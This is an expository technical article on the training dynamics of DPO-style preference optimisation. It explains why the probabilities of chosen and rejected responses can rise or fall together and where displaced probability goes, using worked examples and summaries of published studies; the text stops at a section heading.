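# Raising preferred responses and lowering rejected ones at the same time in preference optimisation

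## What the preference loss asks for, and what it leaves open

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a large language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate good answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). Each training example in preference optimisation contains a prompt and two responses, which form a preference pair. A person or another model judged one, the chosen response, to be better than the other, the rejected response.

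Training on pairs of chosen and rejected responses often makes both responses less probable, or both more probable, while the training loss keeps improving. One would expect the chosen response to become more probable and the rejected one less probable. This happens partly because of how a model's weights respond to an update. A more basic reason is that the loss doesn't specify whether each response's probability should rise or fall.

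### From a pair of responses to a loss

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these token probabilities, so its natural logarithm is a sum:

log-probability of a response = sum over its tokens of log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

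A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.3, has a log-probability of about −120. A log-probability never exceeds zero, and it tends to be lower for longer responses. Adding 1 to it multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

Responses start with very different log-probabilities, so most methods measure change against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A response's log-ratio is its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The margin is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. Both log-ratios are zero at the start of training because the two models are identical then.

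Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a loss on this quantity. For a single pair the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β × margin), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns the scaled margin into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability the model gives to the annotator's verdict. The positive constant β sets the scale. A margin of 10 at β = 0.1 produces the same loss as a margin of 2 at β = 0.5, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference before the loss flattens out.

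The sigmoid also determines how strongly each pair affects the model. Every update pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down with the same weight, β × σ(−β × margin). *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that every pair begins with a margin of zero and a sigmoid factor of 1/2, and that the factor shrinks as the margin grows. At β = 0.1, the factor is 0.27 for a margin of 10 and below 0.01 for a margin of 50. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

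The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method that DPO was meant to simplify. That method trains the model to get a high reward, with a penalty for straying from the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. The best solution has a closed form, in which the probability of each response is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β × log-ratio + β × log Z. The Bradley–Terry model of preferences takes the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another to be σ of the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z term cancels in the difference, leaving only β × margin.

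That cancellation makes DPO practical, because nobody can sum over all possible responses to compute Z. But it also removes information about how high the two log-ratios should be. That depends on Z, and so on the rewards of all the other responses to the prompt, which a single pair doesn't provide.

### One constraint for two probabilities

Suppose three models have each finished training on the same pair, with β = 0.1. In the first, the chosen log-probability has risen by 2 and the rejected one has fallen by 8. In the second, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities have fallen by 5 and 15, respectively. In the third, they have risen by 15 and 5.

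| Pattern | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated movement | +2 | −8 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Joint fall | −5 | −15 | 10 | 0.313 |
| Joint rise | +15 | +5 | 10 | 0.313 |

All three models started with a loss of 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) and ended with a loss of −log σ(1) = 0.313. Yet the first model is about seven times as likely as before to write the chosen response, and the second is about 150 times less likely to do so. In the third, the rejected response has become about 150 times more likely, which would be a bad result if that response were unsafe. A positive margin rules out only the case where the chosen response becomes less likely and the rejected one becomes more likely.

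Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, which Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *C-3DPO* that the loss supplies one equation for two unknown probabilities. Their example uses a soft label, which treats the chosen response as better with probability 10/11 instead of certainty, so that the best margin is finite. With β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the loss is lowest wherever the chosen response is exactly 20 times as probable as the rejected one. This is true of (0.4, 0.02), where both probabilities are above their starting values, and of (0.004, 0.0002), where both are far below. (The paper prints 0.001 instead of 0.004, which would make the ratio 5.) At a ratio of 20, the two probabilities can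 rise together only until they sum to one, at about 0.95 and 0.05, but they can keep falling together towards zero.

DPO was derived with a KL penalty that was supposed to keep the model near the reference, and Guo and colleagues give what seems to be the right explanation of why it can fail to do so. They split the loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a regulariser that does not. Over every possible response, the regulariser reaches zero only when the trained model equals the reference, so it restrains absolute probabilities. But real training data contain only a handful of responses per prompt. Computed on those alone, the regulariser depends only on the differences between their log-ratios, so it does not stop the log-ratios from all rising or falling together.

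The argument also applies to many losses other than DPO. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) describes most pairwise approaches as minimising some function of the difference between two scores, and Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, fit DPO and four other published losses into one such formula. Replacing the sigmoid with another curve can change how far apart the two scores end up, or how quickly they get there. But if the new loss still depends only on the difference, it does not determine whether the pair as a whole should move up or down.

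### Why the lowest loss does not require a likelier chosen response

Ordinary labels treat the annotator's verdict as certain, so no finite margin minimises the loss, which keeps falling towards zero as the margin grows without limit. Lowering the rejected response's probability is enough to produce this growth, because its log-probability goes to minus infinity as its probability goes to zero. The loss can therefore approach zero while the chosen response's probability stays fixed at any value above zero, however small.

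*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the DPO loss as a contour map, with the chosen probability on one axis, the rejected probability on the other, and reference values of 0.4 and 0.1. The loss is lowest along the whole edge where the rejected probability is near zero, whatever the chosen probability. Suppose β = 0.1, and the chosen response rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while the rejected one falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This is a good outcome, and the loss is 0.55. If the chosen response instead falls to 0.04 and the rejected one falls to one in a million, the loss is 0.34, so training favours this second outcome. Raising the chosen probability from 0.4 to 1 would add only 0.92 to the margin, while lowering the rejected probability can add any amount.

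The chosen response has little room to rise on the map partly because the starting probabilities are large. In a real model, a long response that starts at a log-probability of −120 has plenty of room. The map also shows where the loss is low, which does not determine the path training takes. Both responses depend on the same network weights, so an update aimed at one also changes the probability of the other (gradient entanglement), and a step along the map's steepest slope may not be possible.

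Still, there are reasons to expect a downward drift. Pretraining and SFT leave both responses far more probable than meaningless text. Guo and colleagues argue that further training tends to lower these probabilities, because networks forget some of what they learned earlier as they learn new things, and that nothing in the loss restores them once the margin is wide. This explanation is plausible but largely untested. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves that DPO training steadily lowers an upper bound on the probability of the chosen response in a toy model that scores a response by its token counts and ignores their order. The probability a pair loses must go to other responses, often to the one that was already most likely (the squeezing effect).

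### What training runs have shown

Reports of chosen and rejected log-probabilities falling together began to appear in 2024. According to *MaPPO* (2025), Pal and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues showed that year that the DPO gradient often lowers the chosen log-probability. In April, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) plotted the same decline on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and found it especially in models first trained with SFT on the chosen responses. In October, Razin and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement, in which the average chosen log-probability ends lower than it began even though the loss improves.

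The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses sometimes rise together, though this has had less attention. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, tracked both on held-out examples from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. One of their plots shows both trending upwards, most clearly near the end of training, and another shows both trending downwards, with the margin between them growing in each case.

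A single run can also move from one pattern to another. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO. The chosen log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one fell throughout, so measurements taken only early in the run would have missed the decline. The paper concludes that DPO ensures only a relative improvement, which is right for log-probabilities. It also claims that the gap between the raw probabilities cannot shrink, but this is not true in general. If the chosen response starts out more likely than the rejected one, it can lose more probability in absolute terms even as the log-probability margin widens.

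### When separated movement is the right goal

This is a defect only if the chosen response should become more probable and the rejected one less probable. Yuan and colleagues describe situations where that is the goal. In mathematics and coding, the chosen responses may be human demonstrations, and when a strong model is distilled into a small one, the strong model writes them. These responses are worth imitating in their own right, so their probability should rise, or at least not fall. In safety training, rejected responses that should never appear have to become less probable, and a wider margin between chosen and rejected responses does not guarantee this.

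A "chosen" label means only that one response was preferred to another, and both may be poor. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a dataset whose chosen responses tend to score 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones score 6. A model that already writes answers worth 9 may get worse if the chosen responses become more probable. They estimate that weaker models than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, so anyone training that model on those pairs has reason to be wary if the chosen log-probability rises.

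The goal is least clear when both responses come from the model itself, as in the original DPO pipeline, where people compare responses sampled from the reference model. The average log-probability of such responses must fall if training changes the model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the average log-ratio for these responses equals minus the KL divergence between the reference and the trained model, and so is negative whenever the two models differ. Intuitively, training can only take probability from what the reference model used to write.

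For fresh pairs sampled in this way, a little algebra then gives

average chosen log-ratio = half the average margin − KL divergence

With an average margin of 10, the chosen responses rise on average only if the divergence stays below 5, and a joint rise of both averages is impossible. (On the training pairs themselves, which the model may partly memorise, the identity need not hold.)

The same paper extends the point to a common recipe in which SFT on the chosen responses produces the reference model. If that model matched the distribution of chosen responses exactly, any later change to it would lower their average log-probability. Real SFT only approximates this distribution, so in practice the average only tends to fall. The experiments fit this reasonably well. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on TL;DR, the log-ratios of both chosen and rejected responses declined when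 SFT came before DPO, while the chosen log-ratio stayed above zero without SFT.

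## How an update to one response moves the other

The probabilities of both responses depend on the same network weights, so a training step aimed at one response also changes the probability of the other. We can use basic calculus to estimate the size of this change and to work out when both probabilities will rise or both will fall.

### One step of DPO

The gradient of a log-probability lists, for each weight in the network, the rate at which the log-probability changes as that weight increases. Here g_w is the gradient for the chosen response and g_l is the gradient for the rejected one (w for winner, l for loser). When the weights change slightly, a log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its gradient and the list of weight changes, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This first-order approximation treats the log-probability as a linear function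 of the weights over one small step.

For a single pair, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the weights by

weight change = C × (g_w − g_l), with C = η × β × σ(−β × margin)

where η is the learning rate. Taking the inner product with each gradient in turn gives

change in chosen log-probability ≈ C × (g_w·g_w − g_w·g_l)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ C × (g_w·g_l − g_l·g_l)

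The term g_w·g_l appears in both lines, and Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. If g_w·g_l is zero, each response's log-probability changes as if the other response were absent. If it is positive, weight changes that raise one log-probability tend to raise the other, so lowering the rejected response's log-probability also lowers the chosen one's, and raising the chosen one's also raises the rejected one's.

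Jian and colleagues derived the same expressions for probabilities instead of log-probabilities. Each expression gains a factor equal to the response's current probability, which changes the size of the probability's movement but not its direction. They also computed the two brackets during their DPO run on Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, where the chosen response's probability first rose and then fell. The chosen bracket began positive and later turned negative, while the rejected bracket stayed negative, so the signs matched the directions in which the two probabilities moved.

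The conditions are easier to read in terms of lengths and angles. Let a be the length of g_w, b the length of g_l, and ρ the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. Then g_w·g_l = ρab. A DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response when ρ is below a/b, and lowers the probability of the rejected response when ρ is below b/a.

| Case under DPO | Condition | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability |
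|---|---|---|---|
| Separated movement | ρ is below both a/b and b/a | Rises | Falls |
| Joint fall | ρ is above a/b | Falls | Falls further |
| Joint rise | ρ is above b/a | Rises further | Rises |

The remaining combination, in which the chosen response becomes less likely and the rejected one more likely, cannot occur to first order, because the change in the margin is C times the squared length of g_w − g_l, which is never negative.

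Since ρ is at most 1, the response with the longer gradient always moves in the intended direction, and only the one with the shorter gradient can move the wrong way. For DPO to move both responses up or both down, their gradients must therefore differ in length as well as point in similar directions.

Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response's gradient is often larger than the chosen one's, which lowers the probability of both responses. One likely reason is how a language model turns scores into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to those scores is close to zero when the token is almost certain and grows as the token becomes less likely. DPO makes the rejected response less likely, so its gradient may grow during training. This could also explain why the probability of a chosen response rises early in training and falls later, as Jian and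 colleagues found, though they did not test this explanation.

### Any loss comes down to two weights

DPO pushes on both responses with equal weight, but other losses need not. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, write the step for any loss that depends on the two log-probabilities as

weight change = η × (d_w × g_w − d_l × g_l)

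They call d_w and d_l incentive coefficients. The coefficient d_w is the rate at which the loss falls as the chosen log-probability rises, and d_l is the rate at which it falls as the rejected log-probability falls. Two losses applied to the same model and the same pair share the gradients g_w and g_l and differ only in these two numbers. (Losses that weight some tokens more than others also change the gradients.)

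The table gives the coefficients for several losses, mostly following Chen and colleagues. D is the chosen log-probability minus the rejected log-probability, without a reference model, and W and R are the chosen and rejected log-ratios.

| Loss | d_w | d_l | Ratio d_w/d_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × σ(−β × margin) | Same as d_w | 1 |
| R-DPO, which adds a length correction inside σ | As DPO, with the correction | Same as d_w | 1 |
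| IPO, which aims for a fixed margin λ | 2 × (λ − margin) | Same as d_w | 1 |
| SimPO, which divides log-probabilities by length | β × s / chosen length | β × s / rejected length | Rejected length / chosen length |
| CPO, which adds an NLL term of weight λ | β × σ(−β × D) + λ | β × σ(−β × D) | Above 1 |
| SLiC-HF, with an NLL term and a cut-off γ | 1 + λ while D < γ, then λ | 1 while D < γ, then 0 | 1 + λ, then unlimited |
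| KTO, which scores each response separately | λ_w × σ′(−W) | λ_l × σ′(R) | Varies |
| DIL-BCE, derived from imitation learning | σ(−W) | σ(R) | Starts at 1, then varies |
| DDRO, which estimates a density ratio | 1 | e^R / (2 − e^R) | Starts at 1, then varies |

In the SimPO row, s is a sigmoid factor that both coefficients share, so it cancels in the ratio. In the KTO row, σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. IPO's coefficients turn negative once the margin passes its target, which reverses the direction of both gradient terms. The conditions below assume positive coefficients.

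The ratio can also change a lot within a run. In CPO, d_l shrinks towards zero as D grows, while d_w never drops below λ, so the ratio keeps rising. DIL-BCE starts with equal coefficients, like DPO, but adjusts them separately. If both log-ratios fall by 1, d_w rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and d_l drops to 0.27, so the ratio is already about 2.7 and the loss gives more weight to the chosen response.

With general coefficients, the two changes become

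change in chosen log-probability ≈ η × (d_w × a² − d_l × ρab)

change in rejected log-probability ≈ η × (d_w × ρab − d_l × b²)

When ρ is positive, the chosen response becomes more likely if d_w/d_l is above ρb/a, and the rejected response becomes less likely if d_w/d_l is below b/(ρa). Both happen when the ratio is between these two values.

Raising the ratio therefore makes it easier for the chosen response to rise and harder for the rejected one to fall. Adding weight to the chosen response, for example with an NLL term, may stop both responses from falling but make both rise instead. Lowering the ratio to stop an unsafe rejected response from rising can also make the chosen response fall. Changing the ratio can make the chosen response rise and the rejected one fall only if the new ratio is between the floor and the ceiling.

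### The disentanglement band

Chen and colleagues call this interval the disentanglement band:

ρb/a ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ b/(ρa)

At the lower edge, only the rejected response moves, and it falls, while at the upper edge, only the chosen response moves, and it rises. If ρ is zero or negative, the two updates don't conflict, so any pair of positive coefficients raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one.

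On a logarithmic scale, the band is symmetric about log(b/a) and has width 2 × |log ρ|, so its width depends on the angle between the gradients and its position depends on their lengths. Chen and colleagues prove that the centre, d_w/d_l = b/a, tolerates the largest proportional fluctuation in the ratio before either response starts to move the wrong way. At the centre, each response's weight is inversely proportional to the length of its gradient, which scales both gradients to the same length. Yuan and colleagues had proposed the same ratio in 2024, and the automatic rebalancing methods are based on it.

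Suppose the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 1.5, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Their inner product is 1.2. The band runs from 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 to 1.5 / 0.8 = 1.875, with its centre at 1.5. The table sets d_l to 1 and omits the learning rate.

| d_w/d_l | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
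| 1 (DPO) | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| 1.2 (lower edge) | 0 | −0.81 | +0.81 |
| 1.5 (centre) | +0.30 | −0.45 | +0.75 |
| 1.875 (upper edge) | +0.675 | 0 | +0.675 |
| 2.5 | +1.30 | +0.75 | +0.55 |
| 6 | +4.80 | +4.95 | −0.15 |

DPO's ratio of 1 is below the band, so both responses fall. At the centre of the band, the chosen response rises, but the rejected response falls less than half as far as it does under DPO. At a ratio of 2.5, both rise. Above 5.25, the rejected response rises faster than the chosen one, so the margin shrinks, which cannot happen with equal coefficients.

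The band narrows quickly as the gradients become parallel. With the same lengths, a cosine of 0.5 gives a band from 0.75 to 3, which includes DPO. At 0.95 the band is about 1.43 to 1.58, and at 0.99 it is 1.485 to 1.515. The changes in log-probability also shrink. At the centre of the band, with d_l = 1, the chosen log-probability rises by (1 − ρ)ab and the rejected one falls by (1 − ρ)b². At a cosine of 0.99 these changes are 0.015 and 0.0225, a twentieth of their size at 0.8. If the gradients are exactly parallel, every step changes the rejected log-probability by 1.5 times as much as the chosen one, in the same direction, so no choice of coefficients can raise the chosen one while lowering the rejected one.

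Chen and colleagues measured the band during training on UltraFeedback, using Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine was typically positive but below 1, so the band was open. On the smallest model, DPO and IPO repeatedly dropped below the band, and both log-probabilities fell. CPO had a small cosine, so its band was wide, but it often reached or passed the upper edge, and both log-probabilities rose. DIL-BCE mostly stayed inside the band, and the log-probability of the rejected response fell while that of the chosen response did not.

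The larger Pythia model showed the same pattern with bigger drifts. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO produced only a gradual decline in the chosen response. DDRO has separate terms for the two responses but still left the band on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, so separate terms do not guarantee success. These measurements are the best direct evidence that the ratio matters, but they compare runs that differ in more than the ratio. Stronger evidence would come from changing only the ratio and seeing the responses change direction, which Chen and colleagues' reward calibration method roughly attempts.

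### Why the gradients point the same way

The gradient of a response is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, so the inner product g_w·g_l sums contributions from every pair of a chosen token and a rejected one. Some contributions are negative and push the two responses' probabilities in opposite directions, but in most preference data the positive ones seem to outweigh them.

Yuan and colleagues start with responses of a single token, such as "Positive" and "Negative". A language model summarises the text so far in a hidden state, a list of numbers from which its last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Their theorem trains only this last layer and keeps the hidden state h fixed. It also assumes that the model spreads its probability evenly over M tokens, including the chosen and rejected ones. Then

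g_w·g_l = −|h|²/M, while a² = b² = |h|² × (M − 1)/M

The inner product is negative because all tokens share a fixed total probability, so raising one token's score takes probability from the other. DPO therefore raises the chosen token's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The direction of these changes doesn't depend on the even spread. If the two tokens have probabilities p_w and p_l, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to 1 − p_w + p_l, which is never negative.

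When two longer responses differ only at the last token, a training step still pushes their log-probabilities apart at that token. But the step also changes the probability of the text they share, which shifts both log-probabilities by the same amount. If this shift is large enough, both rise or both fall. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this becomes more likely as the shared text gets longer.

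Their edit-distance-one theorem covers two responses that differ in a single token somewhere in the middle. Examples are "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". This time the model is even simpler, with directly adjustable scores at each position and a step that changes the scores after both versions of the text alike. The theorem splits the chosen response into three parts:

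- Tokens before the difference do not change, because their gradients cancel.
- The differing token becomes more likely, by an amount proportional to 1 − p_w + p_l. (The theorem as printed has the sign of p_w − p_l reversed, but the proof has it right.)
- Tokens after the difference become less likely, provided each was already more likely after the chosen token than after the rejected one.

The proviso comes from earlier work by Pal and colleagues, and a small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, and the one that follows the point where the responses differ has probability 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one. The gradients of its log-probability with respect to the two words' scores are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.3, −0.3). They are parallel, but the rejected one is three times as long because the word is less probable there. DPO moves the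 scores by the chosen gradient minus the rejected one, (−0.2, 0.2), so the word's log-probability falls by 0.04 in the chosen response and 0.12 in the rejected one.

That loss is small compared with the gain at the differing token, which is 1 in the same units if the two alternatives start out equally likely, but it recurs at every later position. After 25 such words the losses cancel the gain, and any longer shared ending leaves the chosen response less likely than before. Swapping 0.9 and 0.7 reverses the result, making the shared words more likely in both responses. The same mechanism can therefore make both responses more likely when the shared text starts out more likely in the rejected one.

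Real networks can do worse than the single-token theorem suggests. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses, after brief SFT on the chosen tokens. For the token pairs they list, the chosen token's probability still fell by 0.21 to 0.96 at its lowest point. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten runs with different prompts, dropped from 0.99 to 0.03.

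Training a real network also changes its hidden state. The last layer stores an unembedding vector for each token and scores the token by the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If those two vectors are similar, the chosen token's score rises little, and a third token's score can rise more, taking probability from the chosen token. Yuan and colleagues' theorem rules this out by holding the hidden state fixed.

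For longer responses, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden states as trainable and derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). To compute it, they sum the hidden states along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. The score has the same form as the DPO condition, with hidden states in place of gradients. A high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. In two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, CHES identified the pairs that contributed most to likelihood displacement, while measures based on the tokens alone did not. How strongly an update to one response moves the other therefore depends on how the model represents them, and shared wording is only a rough guide.

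### Testing shared tokens on GPT-2

Yuan and colleagues tested the role of shared tokens on GPT-2 small, using tweets with positive or negative sentiment. The prompt was the tweet, the chosen response gave the correct sentiment, and the rejected response gave the opposite. They trained the model with SFT and then DPO, varying only the format of the answers.

| Format | Chosen response for a positive tweet | What they found |
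|---|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive" | The chosen log-probability rose, and the cosine between the gradients soon became negative and stayed there |
| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment" | The chosen log-probability fell, and the cosine was positive |
| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" | The chosen log-probability fell further, and the cosine was higher |
| Prefix and suffix | "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" | The gradients of the two sentiment words pointed in opposing directions, while those of identical words had much higher cosines, some close to 1 |

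The results fit the theory's main prediction well. A longer shared ending made the two responses' gradients more similar and made the chosen response's probability fall further, although the preference was the same in every format.

But the experiment does not confirm the exact threshold at which the chosen response should start to fall. In the short-suffix and long-suffix runs, the measured gradients met the condition for the chosen response to rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Another possible reason is that the single-pair condition leaves out the effect of other pairs. "Positive sentiment" is the chosen response for some tweets and the rejected response for others, so updates from pairs with the opposite labels also affect each pair's log-probabilities.

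### Comparing losses on TL;DR

The same 2024 paper compared a range of losses on the TL;DR summaries. Yuan and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one epoch, without further SFT. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a batch size of 16 and low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the network and trained while its original weights stay fixed. For DPO they set β = 0.1.

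With DPO and R-DPO, both log-probabilities tended to fall, and the rejected one fell further. These runs had no SFT on the chosen summaries, so the joint fall can happen without that step, although SFT may make it more likely. SPPO, which gives each response its own target, has a ratio above 1 in the paper's analysis, and its chosen log-probability rose while its rejected one fell. The chosen log-probability also rose consistently under CPO, SLiC-HF, DPOP and RRHF, which all add explicit support for the chosen response. A higher ratio should make it harder for the rejected log-probability to fall under these four losses, but the paper's discussion of them covers only the chosen response.

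SimPO is a less clear success. Its ratio is the rejected length divided by the chosen length. If a response's gradient grows in proportion to its length, this puts SimPO at the centre of the band. For example, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 give a ratio of 1.5, as in the worked example. Yuan and colleagues therefore expected SimPO to help most when the two lengths differ greatly. On TL;DR, however, the average log-probability per token fell for both responses, under both SimPO and a version of IPO that also averages over tokens. For a fixed response, a lower average means a lower total, so length normalisation did not prevent the joint movement here.

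Even where the overall trends separated, the curves for the chosen and rejected responses tended to rise and fall together from step to step. This would be expected if a better ratio changes the relative strength of the pushes on the two responses but leaves the coupling between them in place. The comparison mainly shows that the chosen response moves in the predicted direction when a loss gives it clearly more weight. It cannot isolate the effect of the ratio, because the losses also differed in their other settings.

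### Where the estimate breaks down

These conditions describe one small step on one pair. A real training step averages over a batch, so the change in a chosen response's log-probability depends on the inner product of its gradient with the updates for every pair in the batch. That log-probability can fall because of an update on another prompt, even if the response's own pair is well inside the band. Larger steps add curvature effects that the first-order formula ignores, and the gradients change during training.

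Most runs also use Adam or a variant instead of plain gradient descent. Adam averages gradients over recent steps and rescales each weight's update based on the recent size of that weight's gradient. The rescaling changes the effective lengths of the gradients and the angles between them, so a band computed from the raw gradients may be in the wrong place. For a single pair with the rescaling held fixed, the algebra still holds if every inner product includes the same rescaling, and the trade-off between the two responses remains. The averaging has no such simple correction, because part of each step comes from earlier pairs.

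Chen and colleagues make a further approximation when they measure the band. To save computation, they use the gradients of the output layer, or of the last adapter layers, instead of the whole network. On Mistral-7B, the estimated band was similar in width and trend to the one from the full calculation.

They present the band as a condition that applies at one moment in training and do not claim that it predicts whole trajectories. In a CPO run on Mistral-7B, for example, reward calibration kept the ratio largely inside the band, near its centre, but both log-probabilities still fell together for short stretches.

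## Where the probability taken from a rejected response goes

When training makes both responses of a pair less likely, other responses must become more likely. This is harmless if probability shifts from "Yes" to "yes", but harmful if it shifts from refusing a dangerous request to answering it.

Researchers have offered two main explanations of where the probability goes. In the squeezing effect, it goes mainly to the output that was already most likely, as a result of the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The embedding account is based on the vectors a network uses to represent tokens and contexts, and it allows an unlikely output to gain probability, even one that means the opposite of the chosen response.

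### What a downward push does to the other outputs

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proposed the squeezing effect to explain why long DPO training can make even the desired responses less likely. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the mechanism for a model that picks one output from a fixed list. The model gives each output i a score z_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

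p_i = exp(z_i) / sum over all outputs j of exp(z_j)

The gradient of the rejected output's log-probability is 1 − p_l with respect to that output's own score and −p_i with respect to the score of every other output i. A step of size 1 against this gradient lowers the rejected output's score by 1 − p_l and raises every other score by p_i, so the most likely of the other outputs get the largest increases.

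Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to three outputs. The second is the chosen output, the third is the rejected one, and the first is neither. The table shows the effect of one training step that uses only the rejected output and lowers its probability.

| | Top output | Chosen output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Change in score | +0.90 | +0.08 | −0.98 |
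| Probability after | 0.959 | 0.038 | 0.003 |

The step doesn't target the chosen output and slightly raises its score, but the output loses more than half its probability because the top output's score rises more. The rejected output can lose at most 0.02, so most of the top output's gain of 0.059 comes from the chosen output. The chosen log-probability minus the rejected one still grows by 1.06, which would reduce a preference loss.

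For a small step, another output gains probability if and only if its current probability exceeds a threshold equal to the sum of all the squared probabilities minus p_l. In the example this threshold is 0.797, which only the top output exceeds. The most likely of the other outputs always gains, as Ren's thesis also states. The threshold is higher when the model concentrates its probability on few outputs and when the rejected output is unlikely.

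The effect is different when the rejected output has a high probability. If the top alternative starts at 0.40, the chosen output at 0.10 and the rejected output at 0.50, the threshold is below zero. The same step then changes the probabilities to 0.59, 0.11 and 0.30, so the chosen output gains slightly. Ren explains in this way why DPO often works better with on-policy responses, which are sampled from the model being trained. These responses have a relatively high probability, so pushing them down squeezes the other responses less.

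The effect also gets stronger as the rejected output becomes less likely. In the first example, a second step lowers the chosen output's probability from 0.038 to 0.015, a larger proportional drop than in the first step. DPO's sigmoid factor counteracts this, but it shrinks slowly when β is small. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives" and argues that DPO's weighting often keeps pushing the rejected response down too hard even when the loss is already small.

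### Why the chosen response's own push cancels it, and where the effect returns

DPO also pushes the chosen output up. In the same context, an upward step of size 1 changes the scores of the top, chosen and rejected outputs by −0.90, +0.92 and −0.02. Adding the two steps gives exactly 0, +1 and −1, because the upward step cancels the downward step's increase to the top output's score. The probabilities become 0.800, 0.193 and 0.007, in the same order.

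When the hidden state is fixed, the chosen output always becomes more likely, as in the single-token case that Yuan and colleagues analysed. Razin and colleagues prove the same result and conclude that squeezing cannot fully explain why chosen responses become less likely.

Ren accepts the cancellation but argues that it fails in longer responses, where the two pushes act in different contexts. Suppose the preferred response begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe". Both "think" and "don't" follow "I", so the pushes still cancel at that point. (The thesis counts only the first token as sharing a context.) From the third token onwards, the upward push acts on what follows "I think", and the downward push acts on what follows "I don't". No upward push offsets the downward one in that second context, so it squeezes probability into the most likely tokens there.

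The squeeze can spread to the chosen response because the model uses the same weights for both responses. In the last layer, a training step on one context changes the scores in another in proportion to the inner product of their hidden states. Razin and colleagues found that over 99% of these inner products between two responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. A step that raises likely tokens after "I don't" will therefore usually raise the same tokens after "I think".

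Upward pushes spread in the same way as downward ones but have the opposite effect on likely tokens. According to Ren, the two still don't balance over a long response, because upward pushes are applied to many different plausible continuations and flatten the distribution, while downward pushes keep adding probability to the few outputs that are already likely.

Ren tested this with a small model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the token before it. Each preceding token had a fixed, random feature vector, and only the last layer was trainable. The chosen and rejected responses were random token sequences of equal length. Training on chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter, while training on both with equal and opposite weights made them more peaked. So the squeeze can still occur when chosen and rejected responses are trained on together, if their contexts differ. But the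 experiment measured how peaked the predictions were, which doesn't by itself show that the chosen sequence became less likely.

### Which responses gain during DPO

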